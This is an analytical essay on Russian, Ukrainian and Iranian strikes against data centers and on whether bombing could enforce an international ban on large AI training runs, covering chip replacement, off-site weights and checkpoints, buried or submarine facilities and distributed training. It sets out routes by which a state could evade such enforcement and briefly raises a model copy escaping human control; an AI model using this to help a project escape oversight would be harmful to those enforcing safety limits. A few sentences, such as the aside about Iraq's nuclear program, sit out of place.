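Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in late September 2026. Its defense ministry said the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. The attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

The damage to services varied widely between companies. On September 25 Russia hit a Kyiv building that housed a data center run by the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. A day later it hit a center run by another provider, Cosmonova, whose shutdown took several television channels off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both attacks. On October 19 a ballistic missile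 destroyed another Datagroup center so thoroughly that the company gave up on repairing it. No employees were hurt and backup sites again kept customers' service running, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Ukraine had also stored critical data on servers in allied European countries.

Ukraine retaliated in October by striking three of Yandex's six data centers, at Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. It also hit a data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on October 14 and one serving the social network VKontakte on October 18.

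Yandex runs Russia's main search engine as well as taxis, payments, maps and online shopping. It had rehearsed losing one data center but not three, according to the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Taxi drivers could not reach their passengers, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex said it restored most of its key cloud services within days by shifting work to its other sites. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

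Yandex had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data by November 10. The other 2.84 percent, possibly about 100,000 terabytes, is permanently lost because the equipment is too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used the company's backup tools lost nothing, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex has since made backups the default and opened new cloud zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Iraq's nuclear program also became harder to find after Israel bombed it.

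The Sberbank site at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, was still under construction. h.ua's *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (2026) puts its cost at about $1.5 billion and says that it was partly in use, with completion planned for 2030. A senior Sberbank executive confirmed the strike, according to News.gr's *Ουκρανικά drones έπληξαν το μεγαλύτερο κέντρο δεδομένων της Ρωσίας* (2026). Photographs suggest damage to the building, but it is unclear how much equipment was inside. The regional governor reported that the drone attack on the city also damaged homes and killed one person, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). This raid was the most like the one on Osirak in its timing, since the attacker hit an expensive plant before it was finished, and an unfinished data center contains no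 model that its owner could lose.

### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo and Galushkin at Vladimir. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that four specialists interviewed by the science outlet T-invariant were convinced the attacks had seriously damaged the company's computing capacity. They expected that soot had reached the electronics even where the flames had not. They said cleaning could take months and replacing the chips could take years.

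On October 26 Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and had been moved to new sites. They would return to training language models once running again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the move was easier because the machines do not depend on one another and can work in different places, as cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

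Neither account is fully reliable. The specialists were reasoning from what fires usually do to electronics, and Yandex had customers and investors to reassure. Three days later, Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. But a company is unlikely to move three supercomputers it knows are scrap, so at least a good part of the equipment probably survived.

If so, Ukraine wrecked the buildings and interrupted the training without destroying the chips. The two machines at Sasovo had been out of service for at least 18 days when Yandex made its statement, and the full delay depends on how quickly Yandex can connect all three machines at the new sites. Satellite images could show that the buildings had burned, but not the condition of the processors inside. American and Israeli analysts have the same problem assessing the condition of the uranium canisters under Isfahan.

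### What a strike removes from each kind of program

The table compares what nuclear and AI programs need and how much of a bottleneck each item is. The times are rough and assume that the government or company wants to continue and can pay.

| What the program needs | Effect of an attack on the site | Time to replace | Bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Destroys it | Years; Iraq and Syria never did | Yes, especially for a state that needs a foreign builder |
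| Centrifuges | Destroys those at known sites | Years for a large plant, much less for a small one | Yes for an arsenal, less so for one bomb |
| Enriched uranium | Buries or scatters it | About four years for Iran's 60 percent stock | Yes, but bombs seldom remove it |
| AI chips | Destroys some or all | Weeks to months for a favored buyer, years under an embargo | Depends on who is buying |
| Building, power and cooling | Destroys or disables them | One to four years for a gigawatt-scale site | Yes, unless another site has room |
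| Model weights | Destroys the copies kept there | Under an hour from a backup, otherwise a new training run | Only if there is no other copy |
| Training data | Destroys the copies kept there | Days from a backup, months or more to collect again | Rarely |
| Code | Destroys the copies kept there | Minutes | No |
| Expert staff | Little, since most researchers work elsewhere | Years to train | Yes, but the strike leaves them |

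The last four rows show the main weakness of the second premise, that destroying a data center removes something an AI project cannot soon replace. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. An ordinary commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it to another country in less than half an hour. The text for a large training run is bigger, perhaps 60 terabytes for 15 trillion words and word fragments, but still less than a thousandth of what Yandex lost. Collections of images and video can be far larger.

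AI developers do have one reason to keep few copies of their weights, because each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal them. A company that worries mainly about theft might store its best model in one heavily guarded building, where an airstrike could erase months of work. Once the company also worried about airstrikes, it would probably keep an encrypted copy somewhere else, and one would be enough. The Amazon and Yandex customers who lost data mostly had not expected to need a backup, but a government running a forbidden AI project would expect to need one.

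Expert staff were probably the hardest thing for Iraq to replace, and the raid on Osirak left them unharmed. A strike on a data center would usually spare AI researchers too, because they can work hundreds of miles from the chips they use. They would go on learning while they waited for replacement chips, and if they found a more efficient way to train the model, they would need fewer chips to finish it.

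The chips and the buildings that house and power them cannot be copied. But chips, unlike centrifuges, have an enormous legal market. Iran could not rent another country's enrichment plant when it lost its own. After the attacks on Yandex, Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that many Russian businesses were probably looking for computing power to rent in Europe. A developer that can rent replacements needs neither new chips nor a new building, so it loses mostly money in a strike.

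MIRI's proposed agreement would change this, because a developer that lost an illegal data center could not legally rent another, and advanced chip factories would have to refuse its orders. The second premise is therefore more plausible when a ban is already working almost everywhere. It is much less plausible if a rival attacks today, when companies around the world sell computing power to almost anyone who can pay.

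### Why Yandex's chips are harder for Russia to replace

The three Yandex supercomputers run on A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and contained about 3,800 of them in total when Yandex announced the machines in 2021. An H100 does roughly three times as much training work as an A100, so about 1,200 H100s could replace all three machines. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 each, they would cost less than $40 million. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the equivalent of more than a thousand times that many H100s.

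An American company that lost 3,800 A100s would probably claim on its insurance, rent computing power for a few weeks and order newer Nvidia chips that do more work for the same electricity. Nvidia is also American, and the US government would have no reason to block the sale.

The United States has restricted exports of A100s to Russia since 2022, and Russia cannot make comparable chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* concludes that Russia will be unable to replace them easily. Russian buyers would have to find them through intermediaries, in smaller lots and at higher prices, during a worldwide shortage of advanced chips. Klimarev doubted that Yandex could repair the damage in half a year, a year "or even at all," but he said this before Yandex announced that the machines had survived.

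The same order of chips might thus take an American company a few weeks and a Russian one several years, even if the physical damage were identical. Nearly all of the difference would come from export controls that the United States imposed four years earlier. The effect of bombing Al Kibar similarly depended on North Korea not sending Syria a second reactor. A government that wants an airstrike to cause a long delay also has to control the supply of replacements.

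China designs and makes its own AI chips, though fewer and less advanced ones than Nvidia sells, and its companies also use foreign chips. It would replace a destroyed campus more slowly than the United States but much faster than Russia.

Russia is also a poor test of how much a strike would affect the most advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China before the attacks. It expects the raids to have almost no effect on the global AI race. Ukraine could set back Russian AI without removing anything a more dangerous project depended on.

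### Before, during and after a training run

Large training runs are often interrupted. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers save checkpoints so that a run can resume without starting over. A checkpoint is a copy of the unfinished model and the other numbers that the training program needs to continue. It is several times as large as the finished weights, but a company can still copy it to another site within hours.

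A bomb is a much worse interruption than a failed chip, and checkpoints stored in the same building may burn with it. How much time the developer loses depends on what it has saved elsewhere and what chips it can find. Let D be the number of days the whole run takes at the original site, t the days that have passed when the strike comes, and p the days of progress saved in a checkpoint elsewhere. Let R be the number of days before replacement chips are ready, and s their speed compared with the original ones. Then

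delay = R + (D − p) / s − (D − t)

The first two terms are the wait for replacement chips and the time those chips take to finish the run. The last term is the time the run would have needed without the strike.

Suppose a run takes 90 days and the developer can find a cluster half as fast within a month. The table gives the delay for strikes at different times, including one case in which replacement chips take a year to arrive but are as fast as the originals.

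| When the strike comes | Saved elsewhere | Replacement chips | Delay to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | Nothing yet to save | Half speed, after 30 days | 120 days |
| Day 60 | Checkpoint from day 59 | Half speed, after 30 days | 62 days |
| Day 60 | Nothing | Half speed, after 30 days | 180 days |
| Day 60 | Checkpoint from day 59 | Full speed, after 365 days | 366 days |
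| After the run | Finished weights | None needed to train it | None |
| After the run | Nothing | Half speed, after 30 days | 210 days |

A developer that keeps checkpoints elsewhere loses less time the later the strike comes. If it has no spare chips, though, it can't resume the run until new ones arrive, even with perfect checkpoints. A strike stops a run for long only if the developer lacks off-site checkpoints or spare chips.

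Governments that want good evidence before they attack may act too late. Before training starts, a data center is easier to mistake for an ordinary commercial site. By the time officials are sure that a developer is training a forbidden model, the developer may have saved most of the work. This risk is greatest at sites as large as Colossus 2, which could pass MIRI's limit on training before any government noticed.

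Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. MIRI's draft agreement allows anyone to keep a cluster of that size without monitoring, so someone who escaped with the model's weights could run it on unmonitored hardware. The largest models may need more chips, but still only a tiny fraction of a training cluster.

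Whether destroying the data center helps at this point depends on what makes the model dangerous. If the danger is that a hostile group will ask it how to make a weapon, or that a single copy will escape human control, one small cluster is enough to run the model and the strike has come too late. If the danger is that a government will run millions of copies to do research or fight a cyberwar, the government needs an enormous number of chips. Vogt and Kollars estimate that running a model for its users takes about half as much power as training it. In that case, destroying large data centers would still limit what the government could do with the model and slow the training of its successor.

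Building a bomb uses up enriched uranium, so a state's tenth bomb needs about as much new material as its first. A developer that already has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and needs only hardware to run each copy.

### Replacing the largest American campus

An attack that destroyed every chip at Colossus 2, the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s, would remove roughly 4 percent of American computing power as of the start of December 2026. Epoch estimated that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that the total was growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If growth continued at that rate, the total reached about 45 million by the start of December 2026. In a 2025 survey that covered only part of the world's large clusters, Epoch found about three quarters of their computing power in the United States. If that share holds for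 all computing power, the American total would be about 34 million.

The attack would destroy about 4 percent of the country's computing power. At the same rate of growth, the United States would be adding about 3.5 million H100 equivalents a month, so the loss would equal about two weeks of new supply.

These figures could easily be too optimistic, because they assume exponential growth in a year when chips are scarce. If the world had kept adding chips at the average monthly pace of 2025, the United States would now have about 18 million H100 equivalents and would be adding about 650,000 a month. Colossus 2 would then be about 8 percent of the U.S. total, and replacing its chips would take a little over two months. Epoch's figure for the campus could also be too low. If the true figure is 1.4 times as high, replacement at this slower pace would take a little over three months.

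There is a more general way to put this. If a country's computing power doubles every T months and an attack destroys a fraction f of it, the total returns to its old level after

T × log₂(1 / (1 − f)) months.

If a country's stock of chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, it doubles about every seven months. Losing a quarter of its chips would set the country back about three months, and losing half would set it back about seven.

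The delay for the company that owned the campus would be longer. It would lose much more than 4 percent of its own chips, and other customers have already ordered most of the chips that factories will make in the coming months. The government could order other companies to share, but they would resist, and each chip they gave up would delay their own work. The new chips would also need a building with more than a gigawatt of power, and sites of that size have taken one to four years to build. Companies can sometimes move much faster. xAI, which built Colossus 2, opened its first Memphis data center in 2024 after 122 days by putting 100,000 GPUs in an existing factory. The quickest solution would be to use space and power in other American data centers, with the training run moved to one large site or spread over several.

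A smaller country would find lost chips harder to replace. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, a quarter of them on one campus, and export controls limit its imports to 25,000 a month. An attack that destroyed the campus would eliminate 500,000, and replacing them would take 20 months even if every imported chip were used for that purpose. If the controls became a complete embargo and the country could not make its own chips, it would never replace them.

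This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to sabotage each other. An attack on the largest American campus would delay one company by months, perhaps more than a year, but the United States as a whole by a few weeks or months. The United States could do much more lasting harm to a country that relied on imported chips, and could do some of that harm without bombing, by cutting off the supply.

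## Burying and defending AI facilities

The US Air Force's largest bunker-busting bomb could not dig all the way down to the centrifuge halls at Fordow. An AI developer that expected an attack might want the same protection, and could probably get it for a room holding a few thousand chips. Colossus 2 would be much harder to protect, because it uses more than a thousand times as much electricity as Fordow's centrifuges did, and nearly all of that energy has to leave the site as heat.

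### What hardening consists of

Depth is the most dependable protection, since rock stops a bomb before it reaches the data hall and absorbs much of the blast. The depth needed depends on the attacker. A few meters of earth and concrete may be enough against a drone carrying 50 kilograms of explosive, but a site that might face American bombers needs many tens of meters of hard rock.

Reinforcement includes thick concrete, blast doors and mountings that protect equipment from shock. Servers should tolerate shock better than centrifuges, because they have few moving parts besides fans and pumps. A data hall might therefore survive a near miss that would ruin an enrichment plant.

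Air defenses shoot down or jam incoming weapons. The site also needs protected power, cooling and data connections, because chips that survive an attack are useless without them.

Russia's digital ministry combined these methods in recommendations it approved in October 2026, after the Ukrainian raids on Yandex and Sberbank. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), the ministry wants new data centers built underground or in bunkers if damage to them would disrupt the government for an hour or more. It wants existing sites to have layered defenses and be harder to see from the air. Some operators have already put up anti-drone netting, and the full set of measures could raise their prices by as much as 10 percent.

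Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build data centers underground only as a last resort, after first making backup copies and then spreading its computing among distant sites, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Sources told the newspaper Vedomosti that underground sites could withstand drones and certain missiles, which is a much lower standard of protection than Fordow's.

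### How much power a buried hall would need

Fordow held fewer than 3,000 centrifuges. A modern commercial plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment. At that efficiency, 3,000 centrifuges each doing 5 units of work a year would draw less than 100 kilowatts on average. Iran's machines are less efficient, and pumps, cooling and lighting add to the load. But even at a generous 300 watts per centrifuge, the hall would need only 0.9 megawatts, so a reasonable upper estimate is 1 megawatt, about as much as a few large supermarkets use.

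Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts, or roughly 830 watts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, 1 megawatt would run about 1,200 H100s.

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, which the operator must remove continuously to keep the chip from failing. If Colossus 2 were underground and cooled by outside air that warmed by 15°C, it would need about 69,000 cubic meters of air a second. At an air speed of 10 meters a second, which is fast for a ventilation shaft, the intake openings would have to cover about 6,900 square meters, nearly the area of a soccer field, and the exhaust would need as much again. A 1-megawatt hall would need an intake only the size of a single garage door.

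Water carries heat better. If the water warmed by 10°C, Colossus 2 would need about 30 cubic meters a second, nearly half the average flow of the Thames in London. Cooling towers use much less because they let the water evaporate, but they would still consume about 12 million gallons a day. The largest data centers now use up to 5 million, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

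The mountain would not help much with cooling. Rock conducts heat so slowly that during a 90-day training run the warmth would spread only a few meters from the tunnel walls. Cool rock does save money, as advocates of building in old mines say, but the saving matters mainly for small halls.

Floor space is less of a problem. One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a site like Colossus 2 would need at most about 10,000 racks. With aisles, they might occupy 50,000 square meters, or seven soccer fields. Mining companies dig out larger spaces. A government could therefore put the chips of a gigawatt campus under a mountain, but it would have to leave most of the cooling equipment outside.

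A buried data center would also need power. A 1-megawatt hall could run for 90 days on about 580 cubic meters of diesel, less than a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. Colossus 2 would need about 290 pools of diesel for the same period, and its generators would need still more air. In practice, a campus that size depends on power lines or a large power station, both of which are hard to bury.

An attacker who could not reach the buried chips might still stop them from running by cutting off their power and cooling. The delay would last until these were repaired, and the developer would keep the chips, which are the hardest part to replace under an embargo. Even partial burial could therefore be very useful to a country like Russia.

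A small hall is also easier to keep secret. Iran worked on Fordow for years before Western leaders revealed it. A gigawatt campus has high-voltage lines and gives off enough heat to show up on satellite images, so hiding it is nearly impossible, even underground. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of the Stargate UAE data center, whose location was not public.

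### Data centers already underground

Companies have put data centers in bunkers and mines for years, mostly to store data securely. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) lists several, including one in a former Soviet military bunker outside Moscow and a planned Swedish site in a wartime air-raid shelter in Gothenburg. In 2021, Oracle announced a cloud site 50 meters underground in Israel. Criminals ran a data center in a Cold War bunker at Traben-Trarbach, Germany, until police raided it in 2019. A bunker offers little protection from the government that controls the land around it, so hardening matters mainly when the host government supports the developer.

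Most of these sites are small, but two show that underground data centers can be much bigger than a centrifuge hall. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, built one in hillside tunnels in Guizhou that was planned to hold about 300,000 servers. If each drew 300 watts, they would need 90 megawatts. In Norway, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter is in a former mineral mine beside a fjord, and its operator has advertised a capacity of up to about 200 megawatts. Cold water from the fjord cools the servers. Few countries have an empty mine, deep cold water and plentiful electricity in the same place.

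The American military is interested in much smaller installations. The companies Traysar and Armada are developing AI data centers that troops could bury quickly with a truck-mounted drill, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). Such units could keep a base's AI systems running during an attack, but they are far too small to train a leading model.

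### The United Arab Emirates changes its plans

Abu Dhabi offers the clearest test of what a rich government does when it fears for a very large AI campus. In 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centers. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project whose first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. The Times of Israel reported that the opening phase would probably have 100,000 Nvidia chips.

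After Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March, Emirati officials began to reconsider their own AI data center plan. Six people familiar with the discussions described the changes to Reuters, in a report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase will go ahead roughly as planned, with some protection against air attack. The other 4 gigawatts will probably be split among several sites around the country. Officials are considering building some of these sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

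Reuters could not find out how much this would cost or how close the government was to a decision. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

The plan is consistent with the arithmetic about heat. The UAE can pay for almost anything and has mountains in the north and northeast, but nobody has suggested putting all 5 gigawatts inside them. Officials apparently want to protect a small amount of valuable data under rock and rely on distance to protect most of the computing. They may also have judged that Iranian drones and missiles don't justify anything stronger. A government that expected American bombers might accept a smaller campus so that it could be buried deeper.

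Other projects in the region face the same choice. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute. An analyst quoted by The National (2026) expects the threat from Iran to lead to more underground data centers in the Gulf. Dubai may also bury part of its new airport, Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

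### Defending data centers from the air

A campus too large to bury can still have air defenses. In an article on the March attacks, Kutuzov quotes Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defense institute RUSI, who said that data centers cannot be hidden but can have air defense systems. The article also quotes Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of technology policy at Aalto University in Finland, who thought that large operators such as Amazon might one day buy their own air defenses, much as shipping companies arm themselves against pirates.

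ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup that hopes to sell autonomous interceptor drones to guard data centers, airports and power grids. The Russian government has only recently let private companies have such equipment, and the security consultant Alexey Lukatsky says in Вести.ru's *ЦОДы под прицелом* that these companies have nobody trained to use it.

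Supply is a tighter limit on interceptors than price. Manufacturers make only several hundred Patriot missiles a year, and armies want all of them. Each missile costs about $4 million, which is far more than the drone it may have to shoot down but very little next to a $30 billion data center.

American planners have barely started on protecting AI data centers from military attack. The American Security Project recommends spending an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses for them by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion more on computing. A single Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1 billion, so the entire $2 billion would buy at most two. The proposal mainly addresses hackers, insiders and intruders, who are more likely threats inside the United States than bombers.

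Air defense can stop many of the drones that Iran and Ukraine have used, but it has a poor record of protecting nuclear sites from determined air forces. Israeli aircraft reached Osirak and Al Kibar, and American bombers reached Fordow, all without losing a plane. A state defying a ban that the United States and China both enforced would face air forces like these.

### Will the threat of strikes drive AI underground?

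Threatening to bomb data centers gives their owners a reason to protect them. Iran moved its centrifuge work into a mountain after sabotage at Natanz, and Russia issued its recommendations within weeks of the raids on Yandex. If AI developers respond the same way, a policy of strikes will work best at first and become less effective as governments adapt. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI raise this possibility about sabotage in general in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), asking whether each side might strengthen its defenses until the other has no methods of sabotage left.

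Cost alone is unlikely to stop operators from burying data centers. A consultant quoted by ServerNews estimates that an underground data center costs 30 to 40 percent more to build than a comparable surface one, because of the digging, waterproofing and ventilation. Another analyst, quoted in Lenta.ru's *Строительство дата-центров в отработанных угольных карьерах назвали слишком дорогим* (2026), says it costs several times more. The two may have had different projects in mind. The drone specialist Andrei Bezrukov points out in Говорит Москва's *Эксперт предложил «заглубить» дата-центры* (2026) that using an existing cavity is fairly cheap but digging a deep new one is expensive. He prefers a compromise in which builders set the halls just below ground, pile earth around them and strengthen the roof.

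Both estimates cover only construction, and the chips in an AI data center usually cost more than the building. If computing equipment accounts for two thirds of the total cost, a building that costs 40 percent more raises the total by about 13 percent. Even tripling the cost of the building would raise the total by only two thirds, and a government that believed its survival depended on AI would pay that.

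Time is a much bigger obstacle. Lukatsky thinks an underground data center takes at least 9 to 12 months to build (Попов, 2026, *Эксперт оценил сроки запуска подземных центров обработки данных в РФ*). That may be realistic for a modest hall in an old mine, but Iran took more than four years from starting construction at Fordow to first enriching uranium there, and it is still digging at Pickaxe Mountain six years after announcing the project. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its recent rate for three years, it would be 36 times as large, and a hall designed today for a leading cluster would hold only a minor one if it opened then.

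American companies are in a hurry to build data centers, so they are unlikely to choose the slower option of building inside a mountain unless their government insists. The American Security Project estimates that in May 2026 about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was already at a standstill, mainly for lack of power.

Slow construction is also dangerous because a rival that sees a government tunneling into a mountain may decide to attack before the site becomes too strong. Barak made this argument about Iran's zone of immunity, and Israel destroyed both Osirak and Al Kibar before they started operating. So hardening a site could bring forward the attack it was supposed to prevent, especially if the government dug in openly and had nothing else to deter an attacker.

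### Banning bunkers and submarines

Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could agree not to harden their AI facilities, for example through an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. They mention the idea in a list of research questions and do not work out the terms.

The idea resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Barnett and Scher cite that treaty as an example of governments stabilizing nuclear deterrence. A state that could build superintelligence under a mountain, safe from attack, would likewise have less to fear from MAIM.

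A ban on underground data centers would also be useful under MIRI's draft agreement, because monitoring can end as suddenly as it did at Fordow. If every monitored data center were above ground, a government that expelled its inspectors would not already have one fortified against attack.

Many governments would object to a ban on burying or defending AI facilities for ordinary security reasons. The UAE wants protection from Iran, and a ban would require it to leave its facilities exposed to Iranian missiles so that the United States or China could bomb them if necessary. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reasons to keep some servers in bunkers. A workable ban would probably need to exempt small sites, but people could still use those sites for forbidden work.

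A data center in a submarine would be much harder to find than one under a mountain. Seawater would cool it, and a missile submarine's reactor can deliver perhaps 40 megawatts of useful power, enough to run about 48,000 H100s if all of it went to computing. Those chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in half a day. A real submarine would have much less computing power, because it has little room and needs power for itself, but even a tenth as much would pass the limit in five days. Data centers in orbit would be easier to find and destroy, because anyone with a good radar can track a satellite and four countries have shot one down.

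### What size of facility could be hardened today

The table assumes that each site uses electricity as efficiently as Colossus 2 and runs its chips at half their maximum speed. The last column is a rough judgment that assumes a capable government started work now and had a few years.

| Power | H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match a 90-day run at Colossus 2 | Could it be hardened? |
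|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1,200 | 19 days | About 300 years | Yes, to Fordow's standard |
| 20 MW | 24,000 | 23 hours | 15 years | Probably, with some cooling equipment exposed |
| 200 MW | 240,000 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 18 months | Only at rare sites such as Lefdal, with power exposed |
| 1,246 MW | 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 90 days | Against drones and some missiles, but not heavy bombers |
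| 5,000 MW | 6 million | 6 minutes | 22 days | Only by dividing it among several sites |

Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on what the attacker is trying to stop. A project to train the world's most capable model needs a campus too big to bury, so for now it remains within reach of a strong air force. MAIM is about this kind of project. MIRI's agreement also forbids much smaller ones, and a developer could do a forbidden training run in under three weeks with no more power than Fordow's centrifuges used. Bombing would be a poor way to enforce that limit, so the coalition would have to rely on tracking chips.

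The hardened sites will also become more useful over time. Better training methods let a developer train the same model with less computing, and newer chips do more work per watt, so in a few years a 20-megawatt hall will be able to train models that now need a large campus. Today a government could probably protect a few tens of megawatts nearly as well as Iran protected Fordow. To train a leading model with that much protection, it would need many such halls and a way to make them work together.

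## Training AI across many sites

A developer that divides a training run among ten halls has to keep ten copies of the model in sync. Until recently this required very fast, short-distance connections, which is the main reason companies trained their largest models on single campuses. Researchers have since found ways for distant sites to exchange much less data, and in April 2026 Google announced that it had trained a model across four regions of the United States. The long-distance runs that developers have described in detail are still far smaller than the leading runs. But a government that feared airstrikes would probably find it easier to spread a gigawatt of computing around the country than to bury it.

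### Why companies put their chips in one place

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. In a large run, many groups of chips share the batch, each with its own copy of the model. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that all the groups must exchange gradients and apply the same update before any starts the next step. Otherwise the copies would diverge. The chips within a group also pass partial results to one another, because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second.

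Since every group waits for the slowest, one broken chip can stall the whole cluster. Engineers therefore packed the chips close together and joined them with the fastest cables available. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that this arrangement helps governments that want to control AI, because a few very large sites are easy to detect and belong to a handful of companies. The same features also help an air force target the sites.

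### How long the chips would wait

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each. Each time a site shares an update, it sends 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle for 160 of every 170 seconds, or about 94 percent of the time. If the sites exchange updates only every 500 steps, the chips run for 5,000 seconds before each 160-second wait, so they are idle about 3 percent of the time.

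In general, if an exchange takes c seconds, a step takes s seconds and the sites exchange updates every H steps, then

idle share = c / (c + H × s)

A developer can reduce the idle share by making H larger, or by making c smaller with faster links or smaller updates. To exchange updates after every 10-second step and add only 5 percent to the training time, the sites in the example would need 32 terabits a second, 320 times the speed of their link. Such speeds are expensive but possible. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a capacity of 200 terabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

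The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Sites can compress their updates heavily and send part of the model while they continue training. Distance adds almost no delay, since a signal crosses 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds. The example is also too simple, because real sites run at different speeds and break down. Most importantly, it leaves out the quality of the finished model. Each site trains for 500 steps without learning from the other sites' data, so the combined model may be worse than if the sites had synchronized after every step.

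### Exchanging updates less often

Many of the recent distributed runs use a version of DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All the sites start with the same weights. Each one trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data, then calculates how far its weights have moved. The sites average these movements, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the result. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of chips did as well with this method as with ordinary training, while communicating 500 times less.

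In later experiments, model quality fell as the number of sites grew. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that using eight sites instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting computing by a factor of 1.5. If the loss kept growing at that rate, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much computing as one to produce an equally good model, and 10,000 would need about 6 times as much. Epoch AI acknowledges that the figure for 10,000 is a naive extrapolation.

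Google's newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with eight groups matched conventional training at every size tested, up to 9 billion weights. The largest models have trillions, so a developer planning a leading run can take only moderate reassurance from this, although the method compared better with conventional training as the models grew. A government that expected its main campus to be bombed could tolerate even a 1.6-fold penalty.

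### The largest distributed runs

The largest training run over the internet as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B. It had up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and anyone with the hardware could join or leave. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments. They compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 and exchanged them every 30 steps, or about every 20 minutes. Each exchange took 70 seconds over ordinary internet links, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model one seventh the size, the chips were busy about 82 percent of the time.

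Covenant-72B was roughly as good as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each word fragment. That is about half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement and nearly 50 times the level at which the draft would require approval and monitoring. Each participant's eight B200s do about as much training work as 18 H100s, which is slightly over the draft's limit of 16 H100s' worth of unmonitored chips.

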